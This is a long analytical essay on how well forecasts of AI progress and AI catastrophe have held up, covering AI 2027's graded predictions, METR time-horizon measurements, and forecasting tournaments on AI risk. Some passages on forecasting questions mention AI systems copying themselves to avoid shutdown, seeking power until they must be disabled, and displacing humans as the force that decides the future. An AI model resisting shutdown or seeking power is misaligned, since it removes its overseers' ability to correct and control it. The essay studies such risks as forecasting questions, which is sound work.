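| AI makes AI research 1.9 times as fast | end of 2026 | behind schedule in August, by the authors' own estimate |
| AI completes three-week tasks 80% of the time | end of 2026 | well short, for public models |

Most of the 2025 results come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which AI Futures Project graded its own predictions. For each measure, it calculated how fast progress was compared with the AI 2027 scenario, and it estimated the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's.

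The estimated pace of progress depends a good deal on which score is used. The best score on SWE-bench was 72% when the scenario came out, so a rise to 74.5% is 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or about 19% of the predicted pace. But *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, lists the same model at 80%, which would be 62% of the predicted pace. The higher score seems to come from runs that used extra computing power, and the scenario didn't specify which kind of run would count.

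The task time horizon has a similar problem. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which they admit contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have raised the overall pace from 65% to 75%, but the forecasters had a fair reason not to do that, since seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power.

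By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. The new estimate isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because the project had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including its SWE-bench prediction, which was badly wrong. The project was open about this and about the failure of the section on China.

A larger worry is that adjusting the forecast's pace can make it fit almost any result. If progress runs at 65% of the predicted speed, the takeoff arrives later, and at 30% it arrives later still. The authors say they first check whether events are "roughly on track" or "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they didn't say in advance what veering off would look like. So far we can check only the gradual part of the story, and someone who expected steady progress and no takeoff could have written much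 the same account of 2025.

### Updating, or moving the deadline?

In early 2026 several newspapers reported that AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replies that the newspapers had compared two different kinds of estimate. The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year, whereas the later dates were medians, by which they thought AGI had an even chance of having arrived. Someone could think AGI more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other year and still give only a 30% chance that it will arrive by the end of that year.

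The reply includes a history of its authors' median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. The table shows part of that history and adds two later revisions.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons they gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland suspected that people in AI safety were biased towards early dates |
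| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | Kokotajlo joined OpenAI; Lifland had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | their work on the gap between benchmarks and real jobs (Kokotajlo); a new forecasting model (Lifland) |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | progress slower than the scenario (Kokotajlo); a revised model (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | little change |
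| April 2026 | about 1.5 years earlier | about 1.5 years earlier | faster growth in time horizons; impressive new coding agents |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | three methods of forecasting gave similar dates |

This looks like honest updating. The old forecasts are on record, most of the changes come with a reason that others can examine, and the changes go in both directions. A forecaster who is only protecting a failed prediction moves the date later whenever it gets close, but Kokotajlo kept 2027 for over two years, moved to 2030 during 2025, and then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that his median for full coding automation went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

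Changes that large are a reason to doubt the precision of any one date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Project's model had 33 adjustable numbers. Changing only the one that controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially could move the forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The project has since added two methods that rely less on that number. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other AI companies' revenue. The methods' agreement is mildly reassuring, but the same three people chose the inputs for all of them and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

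In August the authors also decided to assume, for all their dates, that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some had already been assuming this, and others hadn't thought much about it. The change makes the forecasts clearer but harder to refute, since a missed date would no longer count against them if a new law or treaty had slowed development.

None of these median dates has arrived yet. A 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the event happens, so probabilities for other dates are more useful. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August, gives a 60% chance of full coding automation by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If the world doesn't slow AI down and full coding automation still hasn't happened by January 2035, his 80% forecast will score 0.64.

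### Ren and Khoja's list

*Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives probabilities and deadlines for 34 events. Ren and Khoja design tests of AI at the Center for AI Safety, and many of their questions have careful resolution criteria. For example, Litt will judge whether an AI has written a number theory paper good enough for a leading journal. Two deadlines have passed, and a third question was resolved before its deadline.

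| Event | Deadline | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI scores over 90% on SWE-bench Verified | end of August 2026 | 85% | yes; Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April | 0.02 |
| AIs forecast geopolitical events better than most trained people | end of November 2026 | 60% | depends on who judges | 0.16 if yes, 0.36 if no |
| AI agents complete eight-hour software tasks half the time | end of March 2027 | 90% | yes, by November 2026 | 0.01 |

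The geopolitical question resolves "yes" if AIs either beat expert forecasters who work without AI or get a better Brier score than a respected forecasting site on "a representative set of questions". Ren and Khoja didn't say who would choose the set, and the result might depend on that choice. The ambiguity matters because this was the only early question on which they named an opponent, the newsletter AI Snake Oil, which had predicted that it wouldn't happen for at least a decade. If that view implied a 5% chance, a clear "yes" would have favoured Ren and Khoja by 12 to 1.

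The successes are less impressive than the scores suggest. When Ren and Khoja published their list, METR had measured a time horizon of just under five hours for the best public model. Even at the seven-month doubling time in METR's older estimate, horizons would have passed eight hours by the middle of 2026, so a believer in slow takeoff could have given the same 90% probability.

Ren and Khoja also give 30 of the 34 events a probability above 50%. Most of them are AI achievements, so rapid progress of any kind would make the forecasts look good. The questions most relevant to takeoff have distant deadlines. Ren and Khoja give a 75% chance that world output will double within some four-year period before the end of 2040, while Metaculus forecasters in 2025 gave the same event a 43% chance by 2050.

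The list from Planned Obsolescence is better designed to show whether its author was too bold or too timid. In January 2026 the author chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task that year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. By August AI had solved the olympiad's hardest problem and had arguably produced mathematics worthy of a top journal, though perhaps not a publishable paper. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. Planned Obsolescence concludes that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted overall, with mathematics far ahead and everyday logistics about on schedule.

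Forecasters have also been too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey designed to track something like the *AI 2027* view. Respondents expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. But they expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

### Three measurements from late 2026

METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. This is far below the three working weeks (120 hours) in the table of *AI 2027* claims, especially since the 120-hour figure was for 80% reliability, which is harder to achieve than 50%.

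The growth has sped up. METR's older estimate of a doubling every seven months implies only a threefold rise each year. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. By November there was no sign of a slowdown.

The comparison over time is rough, though. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to find longer ones as models improved. The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to do the work.

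Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) measures something closer to the feedback loop. Researchers often have more ideas than computing power to test them, so much of their skill lies in choosing the right experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them. *TasteVal* found that Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

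In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed most to recent capability gains. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's public model for late 2025 takes 10²⁷. So at least one leading company kept fairly close to the scenario's pace while training most of its models with less than a tenth of the computation.

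Neither side of the takeoff debate had published numbers for most of this, but we can work out roughly what their arguments imply.

| Measurement | Fast view | Slow view | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task time horizons | doubling times that keep shrinking as AI does more of the research | steady growth that changes with investment and methods | doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6 |
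| Choice of experiments | modest skill, then a sudden leap (Yudkowsky), or growing skill that feeds the loop (*AI 2027*) | continuous improvement | above the best experts, after fast but regular growth |
| Source of progress | algorithms, which AI can improve without waiting for new factories | algorithms and computing power together | mostly algorithms, though Kaplan thinks computing power may be research's most important resource |

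The second row is the most informative. In a 2021 discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky considered how AI would get better at making further AI progress without human help. Christiano said that however he looked at it, AI would improve at this continuously. Yudkowsky expected a level beyond which "things go whooosh", as they did when hominids became human. A doubling every three months is extremely fast, but it is the kind of measurable, regular improvement that Christiano described. Yudkowsky can reply that AI hasn't reached that level yet, and *TasteVal* can't refute this because he never said which level it was.

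### Steady growth and runaway growth

Growth at a constant doubling time could count as rapid capability gain on some definitions. But the theory's feedback loop implies that each doubling should take less time than the one before.

For example, if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from 27 hours, they would reach a working year of about 2,000 hours after 22 months, in autumn 2028. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months but each later one takes 10% less time than the last, they would reach it after 17 months. That is only five months sooner, but by the end of the third year the steady curve would have reached about fourteen working years, while the accelerating one would have gone to infinity, as Bostrom's equation does when improvement keeps getting easier.

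The two curves are hard to tell apart early on. After one year the steady curve would be at about 270 hours and the accelerating one at about 390. METR's margin of error for a single model is usually wider than the gap between them.

The fall from seven months to 3.6 doesn't settle the matter either, since a new training method or a surge in spending could have sped up growth once without causing continued acceleration. To detect the loop, we need to know whether AI is responsible for a growing share of the speed-up.

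In the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. If that trend continued, they would be working at three times normal speed by January 2027, five times by June and nine times by November. He estimates that full coding automation corresponds to a speedup of about twenty times, which this trend would reach around May 2028.

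Estimates of the starting speedup differ widely. METR's experiment found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated a speedup of about four times. If Kokotajlo's other numbers are unchanged, starting from four puts full automation in autumn 2027, and starting from 1.2 puts it in spring 2029.

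Faster coding also has to lead to faster research. If programmers reach nine times their normal speed by the end of 2027 but models improve no faster than they do now, then something else, probably computing power for experiments, is limiting the feedback loop. If models are improving several times as fast as now by then, and money and staff can't explain it, the slow view will be much harder to defend.

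## What happened when forecasting tournaments took up AI risk?

Between June and October 2022, Tetlock's Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. Superforecasters and experts gave probabilities for disasters by 2100 and tried to change each other's minds. Their forecasts hardly changed, and much of the institute's later work on AI has been an attempt to find out why.

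### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease, climate change and other threats. The 172 questions ranged from the price of hydrogen in 2024 to human extinction by 2100.

According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. The organisers next merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team read another team's arguments and could revise its forecasts. Long-range questions, which extended to 2100, could not be resolved in time to award prizes, so the organisers rewarded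 participants for predicting other participants' answers to them.

The table gives the median answers on AI. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
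| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Waiting won't tell us much about who was right, because humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1 (99.62% ÷ 97%). The two groups could reach agreement only through argument, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

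### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. On the four about AI capabilities, both groups had expected much less progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes. The last column adds the likelihood ratios.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio in favour of the experts |
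| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts' 8.6% for the olympiad was close to the 8% that Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and before the rapid progress in AI that followed.

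The four questions were not independent, because better language models helped with all of them. If they had been, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. If a single advance caused all four results, the evidence favours the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of between two and four. That is still a real difference, even though the superforecasters had the better general record.

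Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. One reason is that the experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, which made them less accurate there. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but it removed 0.01 million. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected more of new technology in general.

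Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a rule that predicts no change, or a rule that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but even that didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A good score on such questions is weak evidence that someone would recognise a coming break in a trend, which is what the theory of rapid capability gain predicts.

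The institute had hoped to use participants' short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range estimates to trust more. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This may mean that skill at short-range questions has nothing to do with skill at judging the risk of extinction, or that 38 questions on mixed subjects are too few to identify the skilled people. Defenders of the experts' 3% can point out that this more worried group did better on AI. But experts follow AI test scores for a living, and predicting those scores is different from predicting whether AI will kill everyone.

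More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The result would favour the experts by nine to one if he has, but the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one if he hasn't.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that the tournament had changed so few minds because many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before and had to discuss them alongside a dozen other topics. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic.

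*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so Alexander's explanation probably isn't the main one.

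The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that begins before 2100 and, for at least a million years, keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. The definition is exact, but confirming that a collapse met it would take at least a million years.

| Median probability of existential catastrophe | At the start | At the end |
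| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The participants' main job was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. Most of the questions had to resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured if nobody had found such abilities by 2030.

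Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a 5% reduction.

There is a mathematical reason for such small effects. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25% and a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both think a certain finding has a 20% chance of appearing. If it appears, the concerned person will go to 40% and the sceptic to 5%. If it doesn't, they will go to 21.25% and zero. The gap starts at 24 points and becomes either 35 or 21.25, which averages out at

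(20% × 35) + (80% × 21.25) = 24

So the gap will not change on average. This holds for any finding to which both people assign the same probability, as long as the concerned person remains the more worried of the two. To narrow the gap on average, they need a question whose answer they disagree about, so that the result will surprise one of them. But Rosenberg and colleagues note that in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near future of AI and disagreed about what would come later.

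The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals that their developers intend, while the sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and from AI systems that caught people's attention by seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many milestones in AI capability were weak cruxes for both groups. Few of these 22 people expected results such as olympiad medals or longer task time horizons to change their views much, so such results may not settle the argument about catastrophe.

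Both groups would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. It makes sense to take notice when a colleague whose judgement you trust is persuaded, but someone in the group still has to examine the evidence instead of watching the others.

### Centuries between powerful AI and AI in charge

The sceptics and the concerned group both thought AI would probably become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

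This looks like a disagreement about takeoff. The sceptics expected AI to beat people at most mental work this century, and then expected people to stay in charge for some 350 years. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still need humans. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of disagreement, one of which is how long AI will take to get far beyond humans in all relevant fields. The others are how often AI systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. However, the study didn't establish when the sceptics expected superintelligence, which the Forecasting Research Institute lists among its open questions.

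The groups' forecasts were much closer when they covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen, and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned participants put most of their probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. Nobody will ever score these forecasts, and many participants in both groups stressed how little confidence they had in them. Still, a sceptic who gives 0.12% by 2100 and 30% by 3023 is not claiming that AI is safe, and one told the researchers, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

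The two groups' forecasts came from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

### Conditional trees

Perhaps the participants had failed to think of the right questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a separate project, used a more systematic method to find them. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and first asked each for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would significantly change this estimate. The next event could depend on the one before, so each interview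 produced a tree of conditional probabilities. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of the event in each question, and the risk of extinction if it happened and if it didn't. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much learning the answer would change a forecaster's estimate of the risk on average. A question about a shocking event with almost no chance of happening has a low value, because the forecaster will probably learn little from the answer.

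The researchers express this value as a percentage of the most anyone could learn, which is what an oracle would reveal by announcing whether AI will cause extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues used the same measure in the adversarial collaboration, and describe a question that is 5 to 10% as informative as the oracle. In their example, a concerned person puts the risk of extinction at 25%. There is a 20% chance of a reassuring event that would lower this estimate to 6.2%. If the event doesn't happen, the estimate rises to 29.7%.

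We can get the percentage from the logarithmic score. Someone who honestly gives 25% should expect a score of 0.562, where lower is better. At 6.2% the expected score is 0.232, and at 29.7% it is 0.608. The answer to the question therefore improves the expected score by

0.562 − (20% × 0.232 + 80% × 0.608) ≈ 0.029

An oracle would improve it by the full 0.562. Dividing one by the other gives about 5%.

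The table shows the questions that scored highest in the comparison with popular questions from two forecasting sites.

| Event | Deadline | Share of the maximum value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people in a country of basic rights or property | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the method behind modern AI, reaches a set level | 2030 | 1.68% |
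| Developers have to disable or destroy a costly AI because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% |

The criteria are often very specific. The second event happens if, for example, AI systems stop at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze the assets of at least 1% of its population for more than a year.

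None of the five had reached its deadline by December 2026, so nobody can mark any of them as failed yet, although one could resolve yes before its deadline. The institute plans to start checking in 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they said they would.

The method found better questions than people had been asking. The best popular question scored 0.28%, and among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. One popular question, on when machines will match human intelligence, scored 0.14%. So these superforecasters thought they would learn almost nothing about extinction risk from the arrival of human-level AI. Someone who believes in rapid capability gain would presumably disagree, since on that theory human-level AI sets off the intelligence explosion.

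But the highest-ranked event is a disaster in which AI kills a great many people. A question that lets sceptics and believers agree only after such a disaster isn't much use as an early warning. The ratings also came from only eight people, who were already relatively sceptical and made many of their forecasts very quickly. Experts seemed to care more than these eight did about questions on alignment and advanced capabilities, though the samples were too small to be sure.

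### Did Tetlock's standards do what he hoped?

In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Tetlock and his colleagues wanted a new kind of tournament to help with long-term debates that are "prone to stall out because we lack reliable ways to weigh clashing claims". On the evidence so far, the debate about AI has stalled anyway, but we now know much better which points it has stalled on.

These studies have some value because they mostly ruled out two natural explanations for why superforecasters dismissed the danger: that they doubted AI would become very capable, or that they hadn't followed the argument. The participants also put in writing how much they will change their views when the 2030 answers come in, which people in ordinary arguments about AI almost never do.

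The forecasters may still revise their forecasts as they said they would. But even if they all do, the METR question would close only a twentieth of the gap. Answers to several questions together might close more of it, but the study doesn't show how much, because the answers are probably correlated and the researchers didn't ask how people would respond to combinations of them.

Tetlock also expected people to become more moderate once they knew they would be scored. The concerned group did move a little towards the middle, mostly for reasons other than what the sceptics said, and the sceptics did not move. The prospect of being scored can't put much pressure on people making estimates for 2100.

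The studies don't settle which group to believe. One commenter on the institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration argued that if a long argument fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign the argument isn't good enough. The commenter also thought the sceptics had less to lose by changing their minds, since people who work on AI safety have built careers and a sense of purpose on the danger. Another commenter had pointed out that the concerned group needs longer arguments because it predicts a departure from history, while a sceptic can just say that nothing like this has ever happened.

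The argument from track records seems weaker now than when the commenter made it. It depends on the superforecasters' skill carrying over to AI, but they did worse than the experts on the four AI questions that have resolved. Their 0.12% therefore shouldn't be given more weight merely because it came from superforecasters. These results don't support the concerned group's 20%, which came from different people and concerns a very different kind of event.

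### The continuing expert panel

The tournament recorded forecasts only in 2022. The institute's LEAP panel answers new questions every month, so we can see how its members' views change. The panel includes 339 experts, who answer alongside superforecasters and members of the public (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In most of the early forecasts, respondents expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent.

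Many of the forecasts also underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The experts did quite well by the Brier score, since they had called such an event more likely than not, but hardly any of them can have expected it so soon.

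The panel's forecast of AI's task time horizon became outdated even faster. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The record at the time was an hour and a half, and both groups' median forecasts were about three and a half hours. According to LEAP, METR measured a model at three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

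Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. Todd, who is on the panel, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much. But most of the panel correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now, which matters to the slow view of takeoff.

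Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the members raised their ratings of AI's likely importance by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity counts as an 8 and the rise of humans as a 10, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance. Their unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore nearer to 40% (80% × 50%) than 50%, although multiplying group medians gives only an approximation.

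Even professional question writers can misread a forecast. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been rapid. An expert could answer 23% while being certain that the majority would disagree. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the institute then corrected the wording.

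More recent surveys have covered the consequences of rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, whereas in the slow scenario it is just a capable assistant. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives experts' median probabilities of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity.

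| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 5% when the question wasn't tied to a scenario. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 12% for a catastrophe of the same size. These were different people, so the difference shows how much expert estimates depend on which experts you ask, and isn't evidence that anybody became less worried.

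The scenario describes what AI can do in 2030 but not how suddenly it got there, so it isn't the same as rapid capability gain. Forecasts based on it can still be compared with the theory's economic predictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. At that rate, output doubles in about 14 years. Christiano's test requires growth of about 19% a year even for a slow takeoff. The median expert gave a one in ten chance that growth in advanced economies would reach 10%.

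Even when they imagine AI that equals the best humans in 2030, most of these experts don't expect explosive growth twenty years later. They may be right, as they have been about the economy so far, but they have consistently underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve.

### AI models as forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI forecasters with that of superforecasters. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It even ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction sites, which often need judgement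 about one-off events.

One weakness of the comparison is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Metaculus compares human forecasters with AI systems more directly. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points per question.

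In September the Forecasting Research Institute began to publish AI models' forecasts of catastrophe. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median forecast from four leading models of a 12.3% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, more than twice the panel's 5%. The models' forecasts also differed from one another, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 giving 1.5% for 2050 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra giving 7.5%.

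AI models now forecast as well as the best humans, but we can't rely on them to settle the dispute. Their record, like the superforecasters', comes from questions that resolve soon, and they seem to share the superforecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress. Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, a few months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

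AI models also did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote, as if they hadn't fully accounted for the condition. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought that the models had improved but still trailed the top superforecasters. Most of the theory of rapid capability gain is about what happens if AI reaches a certain level, so conditional questions are where we would most like the models' help.

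## Can forecasts of human extinction be held to account?

Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of human extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.1%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores will be 0.01 and 0.000001, so the sceptic will have the lower, better score. If humanity goes extinct, no one will be alive to score the forecasts. Any scoring that takes place will therefore favour the sceptic, even if the true chance was 10%.

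This also breaks the Brier score, which rewards honesty only if forecasters receive a score whatever happens. Someone who cares only about the scores they will live to see does best by forecasting a 0% chance of extinction, regardless of what they believe.

### Where a number could come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should ignore forecasts of human extinction from AI. They say a state that restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes those people a reason. They add that if the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without seeing their evidence. They don't object to forecasting extinction as research, or to giving probabilities to unique events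 in principle.

Kapoor and Narayanan think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways. One is to point to similar past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. For example, an insurer estimates your risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Choosing which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and the forecast depends mostly on those two things.

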